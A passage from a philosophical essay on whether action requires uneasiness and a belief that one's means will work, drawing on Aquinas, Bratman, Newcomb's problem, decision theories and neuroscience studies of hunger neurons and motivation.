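Gordon thought Mises used the wrong baseline, since God could be perfectly happy now and still see that things would be worse if he did nothing. Callahan replied, as he did about human beings, that seeing this would itself make God discontented now. But Roderick Long's doubt about easily preventable troubles applies especially to God, since an almighty being can prevent any trouble without effort.

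Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, had given a different answer in the *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 44). He held that imperfect agents act partly to acquire something, while God acts only to share the goodness he already has. God alone is perfectly generous, on this view, because he gains nothing by acting. Spinoza knew of this kind of answer and rejected it. He argued that before the creation God could have acted only for his own sake, because nothing else existed. If God wanted creatures, he must therefore have wanted something he did not have.

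Spinoza's objection seems to confuse two senses of lacking. A mathematician who explains a theorem to a child lacks something in the sense that she wants the child to understand it and the child does not yet. But her own understanding is complete, and she may be no worse off if the lesson fails. Aquinas's view requires only that someone can want something because it is good for someone else, and people who care about others do this every day. Human teachers may also enjoy the lesson or feel sorry for the child, but they need not be teaching to get that enjoyment or relieve that pity.

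On Aquinas's account, God acts without any dissatisfaction. Aquinas also held that God is outside time, so God does not wait for a future state. It is harder to say whether God prefers creating to not creating. Aquinas thought that God created freely and would have been just as perfect without a world. If God nevertheless judged it better that creatures exist, he had an ordinary preference for creating them. If he judged creating and not creating equally good, his choice was like the student's doodle, and a weak preference was enough.

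Spinoza's God has no preferences, because he never chooses between alternatives. He would be a complete counterexample to the standard reply if he acted in the sense used here, but Spinoza denied that God aims at anything. When Spinoza wrote that God acts, he meant that things follow from God's nature without outside compulsion.

Callahan defends Mises by saying that he never meant to disprove God's existence and had shown only that praxeology, which deals with scarce means and unmet ends, cannot describe what a supreme being does. Such a being, Callahan writes, might do things "simply because he wants to do them", or might be at play, as in the Hindu idea of *lila*, in which the world arises from divine play.

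This is a large concession. If a god can conceivably want to do something without being uneasy, then wanting does not by its nature include uneasiness, and the argument from "she wants something" to "she is dissatisfied" needs further support. Callahan could reply that "want" means something different when applied to a god. But then Mises should not have said that an acting god must be discontented, because he was applying the human concept of action to a being he thought it could not describe.

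## Whether an agent must believe its means will work

Unlike the football fan who jumps for joy, most people who act are trying to bring something about. Mises thought that they must expect the action to help, but that leaves open how confident they have to be.

Philosophers have mostly argued about a related question, what someone must believe to intend or try to do something. A man who has decided to open a stiff jar at dinner already intends to open it, but he tries to open it only when he grips the lid and twists. He may believe that twisting makes the jar more likely to open and still think it will probably stay shut. The efficacy condition requires only the first belief, so he could meet it while expecting to fail.

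### Expecting to succeed

The most demanding view is that anyone who intends to do something believes she will do it. In 1971, Grice showed how odd it is to say "I intend to, but I might not" with a short conversation, which the course notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* reproduce. A man says he intends to go to a party the next night. His friend says she'll see him there, and he answers that he may not go. She could fairly complain that he had misled her. People also announce an intention by saying "I'm going to do it", which sounds like a prediction.

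But the conversation may show only that people rely on what others say they intend. If the man had said, "I intend to go, but they may cancel my train," nobody would have found it odd.

Gilbert Harman argued in 1976 that the belief also explains how people reason about means. A woman intends to fly to Rome and knows that she can't go unless she buys a ticket. If intending to go involves believing that she will go, she ought to believe that she will buy a ticket, or her beliefs won't fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main difficulty for this argument is that she could make her beliefs fit together just by predicting that she will buy a ticket at some point, whereas she needs to decide to buy one.

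David Velleman went further in 1989 and held that an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. In his view people want to know what they are doing, so a woman who expects to walk to the shop has a motive to walk there, because otherwise she would be wrong about herself. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that she would then have the same motive to fulfil every expectation about herself, even the expectation that she will trip over a step.

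Anyone who holds a view of this kind must also explain where the belief comes from. Before the woman decides to go to the shop, she may have no evidence that she will go. If deciding to go means coming to believe that she will, she seems to believe it because she wants it to be true, which Grice called "licensed wishful thinking". He avoided the problem by dividing an intention into two parts. The woman wills that she go to the shop, and she infers from this and what she knows of her abilities that she will go as a result. His account therefore includes a strict version of the efficacy condition, since she must believe that her willing will be effective.

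Velleman thought instead that she may form the belief without prior evidence, as long as she knows that forming it will make it true. Critics compare her to a man who wants to leap a wide chasm and knows he will get across only if he is confident. It is not clear that knowing this entitles him to be confident when he has no evidence that he can jump that far.

### Ten carbon copies

Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten carbon copies, but doubts that the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. If all ten copies come out, he has made them intentionally, although he did not believe that he was making them. He also seems to have intended to make ten, which would mean that people can intend what they don't expect to achieve.

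A person can also plan to do something without believing that they will do it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) describes planning to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he is absent-minded, especially once he is on his bicycle. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't.

Harman and Velleman reply that people in such cases intend only to try. But if the carbon copier intended only to try, then he did everything he intended even if nine sheets are blank, which he would probably deny. The reply works even less well for the cyclist, because someone who may forget about the bookshop can't be confident that he will try to stop there.

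The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig's view of trying makes this reply even harder to defend. In "Let Me Go and Try" (2021), according to an abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that to say someone tried to do a thing is just to say that she did something with the intention of doing that thing. If so, the man who tries to make ten copies intends to make ten copies, even if we call it "only trying". And if that intention required him to believe that he was succeeding, he couldn't try while he had doubts, which is plainly false.

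Another reply is that the man does know he is making ten copies, in the sense that someone halfway across a road is crossing it even if a car is about to hit her. If the bottom sheet is blank, he can press harder and start again. The reply works when he can check the result. But if he has to seal the sheets in an envelope without looking, he has one chance, and he may rightly doubt that he is succeeding.

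Setiya suggests that forming an intention to do something makes a person more confident that she will do it. The carbon copier fits this description, since he thinks ten copies are more likely than if he had not set out to make them. So does the cyclist, who is more likely to visit the bookshop because he plans to. The proposal requires confidence to rise, but not to reach any particular level.

### Two linked video games

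Bratman agrees that people can intend what they doubt they will achieve, but he argues for a different limit on intention, using an example with two video games. In each game, the player tries to guide a missile into a target, and hitting either target wins a reward. Bratman imagines playing both games at once, one with each hand. He knows he can't hit both targets, because the machines are linked and shut down if both missiles are about to hit.

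Playing both can still be sensible. Suppose each missile has a 20 per cent chance of being on course, and the two chances are independent. If he plays one game, he wins 20 per cent of the time. If he plays both, he wins when exactly one missile is on course, which happens 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and the machines shut down 4 per cent of the time.

He plays both games and hits target 1. He hits it intentionally, because he aims at it, steers by watching it, and gets the missile there by skill. If doing something intentionally always meant intending to do it, he would have to intend to hit target 1. But he tries just as hard to hit target 2, so he would have to intend to hit that too. He would then have two intentions that he knows cannot both succeed. Bratman thinks this would be irrational, yet playing both games is not. Bratman concludes that the player tries to hit each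 target without intending to hit either, and that people can intentionally do things they did not, strictly speaking, intend to do.

The argument depends on Bratman's view that intentions are parts of plans, which people make to coordinate what they do over time and with each other. A plan can't do this if its parts conflict or if it couldn't be carried out given what the planner believes. So a rational person's intentions must fit together into one plan that could succeed if her beliefs are true. Desires don't have to meet this standard. A man can want to play basketball all afternoon and want to finish a paper, knowing that he has time for only one.

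This rule doesn't require anyone to believe that she will succeed. Bratman also rejects a weaker requirement, that she must think success more likely than not. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of finishing a report today and an independent 60 per cent chance of mending her bicycle. The weaker requirement would allow her to intend each, but not both, because her chance of doing both is only 36 per cent. She therefore couldn't combine two permitted intentions into one plan.

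Bratman's rule is about rationality, and he allows that a person might have an intention that breaks it. The absent-minded cyclist, for example, might intend to stop at the bookshop while believing that he won't, though he would be open to criticism for it. Davidson held the stronger view that nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible.

Hugh McCann, another American philosopher, thought Bratman had misdescribed the player. McCann held that the player intends to hit each target, and that having a good reason to try for both overrides the usual requirement that intentions be consistent. He objected that Bratman needs an extra state of mind that resembles intending and guides the missile but doesn't count as an intention. Ludwig's account of trying also favours McCann, since it implies that the player who tries to hit target 1 does something with the intention of hitting it. But Bratman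 thinks "with the intention" is ambiguous and sometimes means only that a desire is guiding what a person does.

Whichever of them is right about the word "intend", the player is certain that at least one of his efforts will fail, and with the chances above he will probably win nothing. He makes both efforts because each adds to his chance of a reward.

### Trying what one believes to be impossible

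Ludwig argued in "Impossible Doings" (1992) that an agent can act even when it believes success is impossible. In his main example, a man's broken-down car is blocking an angry neighbour's. The man is convinced that the battery is dead, but he tries to start the car anyway to pacify the neighbour. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri later used this example in an experiment in *Impossible Intentions*.

Fred Adams objected that Ludwig can't explain what makes this an attempt to start the car. As Ludwig (1995) puts the objection in *Trying the Impossible*, if people can try to do what they believe impossible, it seems he could try to fly across the Atlantic by typing his paper's abstract. Adams thought the simplest way to rule this out was to say that people can't try to do what they believe impossible.

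A less drastic answer is that the man can be trying to start the car even though he thinks that turning the key won't work this time. He turns it because that is how people start cars, whereas nobody flies by typing. He would also behave like someone who is trying. He would listen for the engine, perhaps turn the key again, and stop if it caught. If he were only pretending, he might turn the key halfway and hope that the neighbour didn't notice.

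A clearer case is someone who tries something to prove that he can't do it. A patient tells his physiotherapist that he can't touch his toes, she asks him to show her, and he bends as far as he can. He proves nothing unless he really tries, so he makes a real attempt while believing that he will fail. However, he may intend only to reach as far down as possible, not to touch his toes.

These examples are strong evidence that trying does not require believing that success is possible. They are weaker evidence against the efficacy condition, because each man thinks his action will help achieve the end that explains why he does it. The driver turns the key to calm his neighbour, and the patient bends to convince his physiotherapist.

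A better counterexample would be someone who has no such further end. In 1962 Irving Thalberg described a lifeguard who tries to revive a swimmer although he strongly believes that the swimmer has drowned. If nobody is watching, he can't be doing it to reassure anyone. But a strong belief usually leaves some doubt, and a small chance of saving a life is worth a great deal of effort. If he has no doubt, he may think that the swimmer is owed the attempt, much as Bennett and his brothers thought it right to carry their grandfather's coffin. His aim is then to make the attempt, and he can be sure of managing that. It is very hard to describe a lifeguard who presses on the swimmer's chest in order to revive him while completely convinced that pressing can't help to revive him.

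Buckwalter and his colleagues wanted to know what non-philosophers would say. In their first experiment, 540 American adults read one of five stories, including Ludwig's and Thalberg's. In each story, a character calls something either possible or impossible and says he or she will do it. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the character intended to do it. The average was 6.32 when the character thought it possible and 5.25 when impossible.

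In the second experiment, participants read about a physicist, Sabrina, who says of a mathematical proof, "It's impossible but I will solve the proof." Given a choice between "does intend" and "does not intend", 94 per cent said she did intend to solve it. When the choice was between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", only 46 per cent said she actually did, which is no better than chance. In the third experiment's story, Sabrina also cancels all her other work and puts all her time and resources into the proof. The share who said she actually did intend to solve it rose to 82 per cent.

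Buckwalter and colleagues conclude that people's ordinary concept of intention allows someone to intend what she believes impossible. Their results do show that people will use the word "intends" this way. But Sabrina says that she *will* solve the proof, so readers may have thought that part of her believed it. She also gives up all her other work for the proof, as if she thinks she has a chance. The researchers admit that people often find it hard to accept a story in which something is completely impossible. In the third experiment they excluded anyone who misreported what Sabrina believed, which left 80 people in the "possible" group and only 60 in the "impossible" one.

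Núñez (2019), in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, argues that people can intend what others do even when they believe they have no control over it. A father might intend that his grown-up daughter finish her degree, for example. He may still influence her without controlling what she does, and if he rings her every Sunday to encourage her, he presumably thinks the calls may help. On Núñez's view, he might still have the intention if he thought nothing he did could make a difference, but it would not give him anything to do.

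### A two per cent chance

A person who expects to fail can have a good reason to act. Suppose a woman has lost a ring worth 1,000 dollars to her. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance somebody will return it if she does nothing. For 5 dollars she could put up posters, which would raise the chance to 2 per cent.

Let V be the value of getting the ring back and c the cost of the posters. Let p₁ be the probability of getting it back if she acts, and p₀ the probability if she doesn't. Acting is worth p₁V − c to her, and not acting is worth p₀V. So she should act when p₁V − c > p₀V, which is the same as

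(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

Here the left side is (0.02 − 0.01) × 1,000 = 10, which is more than 5. So she should put up the posters, although she is 98 per cent sure she will never see the ring again.

The inequality contains the difference between the two probabilities, so a high chance of success doesn't by itself give her a reason to act. If she had left the ring at a friend's house, she would almost certainly get it back without posters, so they would be a waste of money.

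| | Chance if she acts | Chance if she doesn't | Expected gain | Worth 5 dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring lost in the street | 2% | 1% | 10 dollars | Yes |
| Ring lost at the office | 60% | 59.8% | 2 dollars | No |
| Ring left at a friend's house | 99% | 99% | 0 | No |

She can sensibly put up the posters even if she believes they are almost certainly useless. Suppose she is 98 per cent sure that nobody reads posters, in which case her chance stays at 1 per cent. She gives a 2 per cent probability to people in her street reading them carefully, which would raise her chance to 51 per cent. Her overall chance if she puts them up is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.51 = 0.02, the same as before.

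This suggests reading Mises's word "expectation" as giving some probability to the means helping, a condition the woman with the posters meets. She would be a counterexample if the word meant thinking that success is likely, or even that the means are likely to help.

The inequality tells us when acting is worthwhile, and people often act when it isn't. A woman who paid 50 dollars for the same posters would be making a mistake, but she would be acting. The condition that applies to her as well is only that p₁ be greater than p₀ in her own estimation. Someone who thinks that the two are equal has no reason to act for the sake of the ring, and animals that seem to have learned that nothing they do matters often stop trying, which psychologists call learned helplessness. She might put up posters anyway because she enjoys drawing them, but then she isn't doing it to get the ring back. (None of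 this requires her to do the sum, and how much an agent must represent about the effects of its actions is the subject of recent theorems on world models.)

### Newcomb's problem

"The probability of getting the ring back if she acts" could mean how likely the posters are to bring the ring back, or how likely she would think it was to come back if she learned that she had put them up. The two are normally the same for posters, but they differ in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and Robert Nozick published in 1969.

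A woman faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains 1,000 dollars. The other is closed and contains either a million dollars or nothing. She may take only the closed box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in the closed box if he forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he forecast that she would take both. He is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Nothing she does now can change what is in the closed box.

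Evidential decision theory tells her to judge each option by what it would indicate. If she takes only the closed box, it is 99 per cent likely that the million is there. If she takes both, it is 1 per cent likely. The expected values are

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 dollars

so she should take one box.

Under causal decision theory, she should judge each option by what it would cause. Let q be the probability that the million is already there. Since her choice can't affect it, q is the same for both options. One box is worth q × 1,000,000, and both boxes are worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 dollars whatever q is.

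Both sides have persuasive arguments. Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so get 990,000 dollars on average, while people who take both get 11,000. Causal theorists answer that the predictor gave the people who take both worse boxes to choose from. A friend who could see inside the closed box would tell the woman to take both, whether it was full or empty.

In the inequality, the action is leaving the 1,000 dollars behind and the end is getting the million, so c is 1,000 and V is 1,000,000. On the evidential reading, p₁ − p₀ is 0.98, so the expected gain is 980,000 dollars, far more than the 1,000 she gives up. On the causal reading, p₁ − p₀ is 0, so she would give up 1,000 dollars for nothing.

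### What it means for an action to help

Mises's condition is closest to the causal reading, because he held that someone who sees no causal relation cannot act. The woman who takes one box for evidential reasons seems to be a counterexample. She gives up $1,000 for the sake of $1 million, but she does not think that doing so causes the million to be there.

She is not quite a counterexample, since she believes that picking up the closed box will cause her to have whatever is inside it. But she has no causal reason for leaving the other box on the table. The case leaves open whether anyone could act without any causal beliefs, though it shows that people can choose between actions based on what those actions indicate.

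There are real people like her. Some Calvinists believed that God had already decided who would be saved and that nothing they did could change that, but that a virtuous life was a sign of being chosen. A believer who lived virtuously in order to be among the chosen would meet the evidential version of the efficacy condition but not the causal one.

Evidential reasoning can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, while smoking is harmless. A man who would enjoy a cigarette learns that smokers get cancer more often. If he judges each option by what it indicates, he seems to have a reason to refuse the cigarette, although refusing can't remove the gene. Defenders of the evidential theory reply that he can already feel how much he wants to smoke, and that once he knows this, lighting the cigarette gives him no further evidence about his genes.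 This reply works if people know their own desires well, but sometimes they don't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third approach, functional decision theory, in 2017. An agent who follows it thinks of her choice as the output of a decision procedure, and asks which output would have the best results wherever that procedure is run. The predictor presumably forecast the woman's choice by running a good model of how she decides. She and the model are then like two calculators doing the same multiplication. Neither affects the other, but they show the same answer unless one is faulty. If her procedure's answer is "one box", the model's almost certainly was too, so she takes one box and expects 990,000 dollars.

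According to functional decision theory, an action helps if success depends on what the agent's decision procedure recommends, whether or not the action causes the success. The gene in the smoking case isn't a prediction of the man's decision, so whether he has it doesn't depend on what his procedure recommends, and he can enjoy the cigarette. The theory therefore agrees with the evidential theory about the boxes and with the causal theory about smoking.

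The theory's weak point is that it requires the agent to ask what would have happened if her decision procedure had given a different output. If that procedure is a fixed calculation, it has only one output for a given input, and the question is a bit like asking what else would be true if 7 × 8 were 54. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to answer such questions, so it is often unclear what the theory recommends outside simple examples.

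All three theories require an agent to see some connection between what she does and what she wants. If she thinks her choice doesn't cause success, indicate it, or share a procedure with anything that affects it, none of the theories gives her a reason to sacrifice anything for the sake of success.

### Certainty about the future

Callahan wrote that people could not act in a world where they knew the future with certainty. There is no point in trying to change what can't be changed, and if someone can change what is coming, it wasn't certain. Mises had written that a man who knew the future "would be like an automaton".

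Gordon disagreed with Callahan in The Mises Review, arguing that what someone knows about the future may include what she will do. Gordon was sure that he would have toast for breakfast the next day, and this did not stop him from eating it. He thought Callahan had confused knowing that something will happen whatever one does with knowing that it will happen because of what one does.

Gordon can be certain of toast in two ways, which give different values in the inequality. If toast will arrive whatever he does, p₁ and p₀ are both 1. If he is certain because he is certain that he will make it, p₁ is 1 and p₀ is 0, since the toast depends on him.

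In his article for the Mises Institute, Callahan answered that he and Mises had meant something stronger by certainty, namely "inevitability with no possibility of alteration". He also doubted that Gordon was really certain, since Gordon might read overnight that toast is poisonous, he might wake to hear that a lawyer would give him a million dollars if he came at once, or a terrorist might blow up his kitchen.

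Callahan is right that certainty leaves nothing to act for if it means that nothing could alter the outcome. But Gordon's certainty is not of this kind, because his toast would not appear if he stayed in bed. The exploding kitchen example shows that people are rarely entitled to be certain about breakfast, but not that someone who was certain would be unable to make it.

Mises may have had a better point about choosing than about acting. The American philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people can't assign probabilities to their own options while they are still deliberating about them. Someone who already knows that she will make toast has nothing left to decide. There is even a technical difficulty for the evidential theory. It needs the probability of toast given that Gordon doesn't make any, which is

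P(toast and Gordon doesn't make any) ÷ P(Gordon doesn't make any)

If he is certain that he will make toast, the denominator is 0 and the fraction is undefined, so the theory can't compare his options. The causal theory can, because it evaluates staying in bed by what would happen if he did, which is that he would have no toast.

But people often act on decisions they have already made. Gordon may have decided years ago what to have for breakfast, but he still has to put the bread in the toaster. On Grice's view, intending to do something includes being convinced that one will do it, so a person who lost that conviction would also lose the intention.

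An omniscient God is a clearer test than Gordon, because no new study or explosion could surprise him. Suppose he knows that the Red Sea will part tomorrow, because he knows that he will part it. He has nothing left to find out and perhaps nothing left to decide, but the sea will still stay closed unless he acts.

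## Evidence on whether discomfort and expected control drive behaviour

Experiments can test the psychological claim that discomfort causes people and animals to act, but not the claim that action involves uneasiness by definition. They can also test whether animals stop acting once nothing they do makes a difference, which bears on whether acting requires a belief that one's means will work.

Rats can't report how they feel, so experimenters usually infer that a state is unpleasant because the animal learns to avoid it, or to avoid places where it was in that state. This is reasonable evidence, though an animal might avoid a state that doesn't feel like anything. An experiment can show that an animal keeps working for something that doesn't relieve the discomfort in question, but it can't show that the animal was free of all discomfort, because the test could miss a very faint one.

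### Drive reduction

Clark Hull, an American psychologist, gave the relief theory its most exact form in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). In his account, a shortage of something the body needs, such as food or water, creates a drive that makes the animal active. If something the animal does reduces the shortage, it becomes more likely to do the same thing next time. Hull wrote the strength of an animal's tendency to act as

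E = H × D

where H is the strength of the habit and D is the strength of the drive. Suppose a rat has often earned food by pressing a lever, so that H is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. After a day without food D might be 50, which makes E 40. After a large meal D might be 5, and E drops to 4, although the rat knows the lever as well as ever. If D were 0, the rat would not press at all.

A rat with no drive is the animal counterpart of Mises's contented man. Hull's drive is easier to measure than the felt uneasiness in Locke's theory, because an experimenter can control how long the rat goes without food. (Computer scientists have since built similar drives into artificial agents.)

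In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats learned to choose the arm of a T-shaped maze that led to saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Hull's defenders could reply that sweet tastes had become rewarding because the rats had associated them with nourishment since drinking their mothers' milk. But that association should fade when the sweet taste repeatedly comes without nourishment, and the rats went on working for the saccharin.

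Hunger can make an animal consume more of something that doesn't meet its need for food. Cassano, Barrile and colleagues (2025, *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*) cut some mice to 40 per cent of their usual food and offered them saccharin for four hours a day. The underfed mice drank increasing amounts over the following days, while mice with unlimited food did not. Hull was right that hunger energises behaviour, but his theory doesn't explain why the saccharin was rewarding.

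Monkeys will also work when there is no obvious shortage to reduce. Harry Harlow, another American psychologist, reported in 1950 that two rhesus monkeys kept solving a six-part mechanical puzzle for ten hours without food or any other reward. Harlow concluded that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things. A follower of Hull could say that solving the puzzle reduced that drive. But if psychologists infer a new drive from every activity they can't otherwise explain, "drive" becomes as uninformative as "uneasiness" on Mises's formal reading. Psychologists can measure hunger by hours without food, which doesn't depend on how much an animal eats. To explain Harlow's result by a manipulation drive, they would need a similar measure that doesn't depend on the monkeys' interest in the puzzle.

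Four years later, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on a weak current by pressing a lever. One rat averaged 742 presses an hour, and almost stopped when the experimenters turned off the current. The current supplied nothing the rat's body lacked. In 1962 David Margules and Olds found evidence against the possibility that it reduced a drive directly, by quietening some circuit that hunger or thirst normally excites. Stimulating certain places in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, made well-fed rats eat, and the rats would also press a lever to get more stimulation there. The current seemed to reward the animals while increasing their drive, the opposite of what Hull's theory predicts.

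Meeting a bodily need can still be rewarding. The Brighter Side's *UCSF study reveals how digestion helps the brain learn to love coffee* describes an experiment in which mice could lick two flavoured drinks. Licking one released glucose straight into the mouse's stomach, and licking the other released water. After six days, the mice directed 81 per cent of their licks to the flavour paired with glucose, up from about 35 per cent. They couldn't taste the glucose, so they must have learned to prefer the flavour from the glucose's effects inside the body, much as Hull would have expected.

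But the same researchers separated the learning from the nourishment. When they silenced cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, the mice didn't learn to prefer the flavour. When they activated dopamine fibres, mice came to prefer a flavour that provided no calories.

### Wanting and liking

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed that dopamine probably produces wanting rather than pleasure, contrary to what many scientists once thought. Rats with almost no dopamine left in the relevant parts of the brain stop eating and would starve without tube feeding. But they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar water on their tongues, and gape at bitter tastes, as normal rats do. They seem to like sugar as much as before without wanting it. Mice with unusually high dopamine run more eagerly towards a sweet reward but don't lick their lips any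 more than other mice when they taste it.

Berridge and Robinson call the pull of a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking". They used the distinction to explain addiction, in which people often want a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Drug users sometimes take a drug to escape withdrawal, but many relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended, when they meet an old friend or walk past a familiar bar. A theory that treats relief as the only motive does not easily explain these relapses, unless the encounter itself makes them uneasy.

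Wanting may well involve discomfort, since craving can be very unpleasant. The separation of wanting from liking shows that how much an animal enjoys something doesn't determine how hard it will work to get it, but not that wanting is comfortable. Berridge and Robinson's "wanting" is also narrower than the ordinary kind. It is a pull that cues such as smells and places can trigger without any belief about means, whereas a woman who gets up to put a log on the fire does so because she thinks it will burn.

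### Hunger neurons

Hunger is a good candidate for Locke's uneasiness, because few people doubt that severe hunger is unpleasant. Biologists have found a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, called AgRP neurons, that become more active when a mouse goes without food. Researchers can make a well-fed mouse eat voraciously by switching these neurons on, and even a hungry mouse may stop eating when they silence them.

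Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, tested whether mice dislike the activity of neurons that cause hunger. The mice learned to avoid places and flavours they had experienced while these neurons were switched on, and to prefer those they had experienced while the neurons were silenced. They also learned to avoid things associated with the activity of neurons that cause thirst. We would expect these results if hunger is unpleasant and animals learn to do whatever makes it stop.

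However, hunger neurons become less active before the animal eats. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded the neurons' activity through an optical fibre in mice that had fasted overnight. When the researchers put a food pellet in the cage, the signal fell by 37 per cent within five minutes, and about 96 per cent of the fall came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of a similar size had almost no effect. Peanut butter in a container the mice couldn't open also reduced the signal, so seeing and smelling food was enough.

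This is a problem for the simplest version of the relief theory. If a mouse ate only to quieten its hunger neurons, it should have little reason to start eating, because they are already nearly quiet. Betley and colleagues had seen the same rapid fall, and thought it helps animals learn which signs lead to food. A mouse that smells food in a corner would feel better at once and learn to return there. Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, also found that a brief drop in these neurons' activity can lead mice to associate a place with food. But this better explains how mice learn to look for food than why they then eat it.

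The following year, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, switched the neurons on before the mice had food and off when it arrived. After an hour of this stimulation, well-fed mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute raised what they ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect was only slightly smaller when the researchers waited half an hour before providing food. The mice would also work for food, pressing the lever that delivered it an average of 223 times and a useless lever only 28 times.

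The researchers then let mice control the neurons themselves. The mice did not learn to press a lever that switched the neurons off, as Betley and colleagues had reported. They did learn to press one that switched the neurons on, but only if they had practised with food in the cage. Mice that had practised without food hardly pressed it. Chen and colleagues concluded that activity in these neurons makes food more rewarding but isn't pleasant in itself. People who take a long walk to get hungry before a good dinner may have a similar reason.

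Some of this evidence fits the relief theory better than it may seem. The neurons were quiet while the mice ate, but something must have kept the mice hungry, and it could have been unpleasant. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* identifies one likely cause, a messenger called NPY that the neurons release and whose effects outlast their activity. So a mouse could still be eating to relieve a discomfort that started earlier. Relief less easily explains why a mouse with plenty of food would press a lever to make itself hungry, because animals don't usually cause themselves discomfort just to relieve it.

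Thirst may work differently from hunger. When Chen and colleagues switched on thirst neurons for an hour and stopped before offering water, the mice didn't drink any more than usual. They drank heavily only while the neurons were active, averaging 508 licks, compared with 3 without stimulation. If that activity is unpleasant, as Betley and colleagues found, thirst fits the relief theory better than hunger does. A single theory of how discomfort motivates animals may therefore be too simple even for eating and drinking.

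### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Scientists still describe the hunger neurons in both ways. The January 2025 review *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* says they convey the unpleasantness of hunger. An earlier review, *Obesity* (2021), called the matter controversial and suggested that the neurons' effect may depend on whether food is available.

The newest evidence supports a combination of the two views. In the preprint *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) switched on the hunger neurons while measuring dopamine in a part of the brain involved in reward. Average dopamine didn't rise without food, but when food appeared, the response was much larger than usual. The response to a plastic tube didn't increase, and the response to cocaine became smaller.

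The researchers then tested whether the dopamine affected how much the mice ate. Suppressing the dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived made the mice eat less over the next half-hour, but suppressing them from the tenth to the fifteenth minute made no difference. In another test, they suppressed the neurons only when a mouse came near the food. The mice approached it as often as before but ate less.

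Bacharach and colleagues conclude that hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes eating more rewarding. If so, a hungry mouse has two motives, and evidence for one doesn't rule out the other. They tested the reward more than the unpleasantness, for which they rely mostly on the earlier work. They also had to switch the neurons on artificially for many of the tests, though silencing them in underfed mice did reduce the dopamine response to food.

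Other recent studies bear on the choice of baseline. *Acute and circadian feedforward regulation of agouti-related peptide hunger neurons* (2025) points out that animals with plenty of food eat without being short of energy, which challenges biologists' long-held assumption that hunger neurons respond to an existing shortage. In continuous recordings from mice, the neurons' activity rose and fell each day, peaking when the mice began their daily feeding. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* (2026) traces some of this activity to cells that respond to predictions about the animal's future energy. A mouse's hunger neurons can become active before it has used up its reserves if its surroundings suggest that food will soon run short.

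These results fit Callahan's view, because they describe an animal that is disturbed now by trouble it foresees. But they also support Gordon's choice of baseline, because the mouse's reserves may be adequate now, and its hunger depends on how they would change if it didn't eat. These experiments don't show whether a prediction must produce a hunger signal before an animal can act on it, and a mouse could also eat because it likes the food.

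### Alone with one's thoughts

Unlike mice, people can say how they feel, although they may be wrong about why they do things. In *Just think* (2014), the American psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues asked people to sit alone in a bare room and entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the best-known experiment, participants first received an electric shock, then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered the same shock. The main analysis covered the 42 people who had said beforehand that they would pay to avoid another one. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women in this group pressed the button at least once.

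Wilson and colleagues thought many participants found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that it drove them to press the button. If so, these participants did what Locke described and accepted a pain to escape a more pressing uneasiness.

*Is thinking really aversive?* (Fox and colleagues, 2014) interprets the numbers differently, noting that 57 per cent of the participants never shocked themselves and only 17 per cent did so more than twice. Since a shock lasts a second or two, nearly everyone spent nearly all of the 15 minutes just thinking. Someone who found that unbearable would presumably have pressed the button more often.

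Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they too had at first expected people to enjoy their thoughts. They changed their minds because participants didn't enjoy thinking very much, even with time to prepare and a choice of topics. This is a good answer to the claim that most people love sitting and thinking, but a weaker one to the point about the shocks, because someone can be mildly bored and press the button out of curiosity.

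*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, a study from 2022, tested the escape explanation more directly. Between 63 and 89 per cent of participants in its experiments shocked themselves, so the basic finding holds up well. In one experiment, the researchers helped some people to think pleasant thoughts and others to think unpleasant ones. Those with unpleasant thoughts found the time more unpleasant and less entertaining, but they did not give themselves significantly more shocks. This suggests that escape from unpleasant thoughts isn't the main reason people shock themselves, though the experiment could have missed a small effect, and some people may well have pressed the button to escape boredom.

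These studies also show that discomfort alone predicts little about what people will do. Many people in Wilson's study disliked the 15 minutes but did not press the button. They might have preferred to leave, but they had agreed to stay and did not want another shock.

### A life with little pain or anxiety

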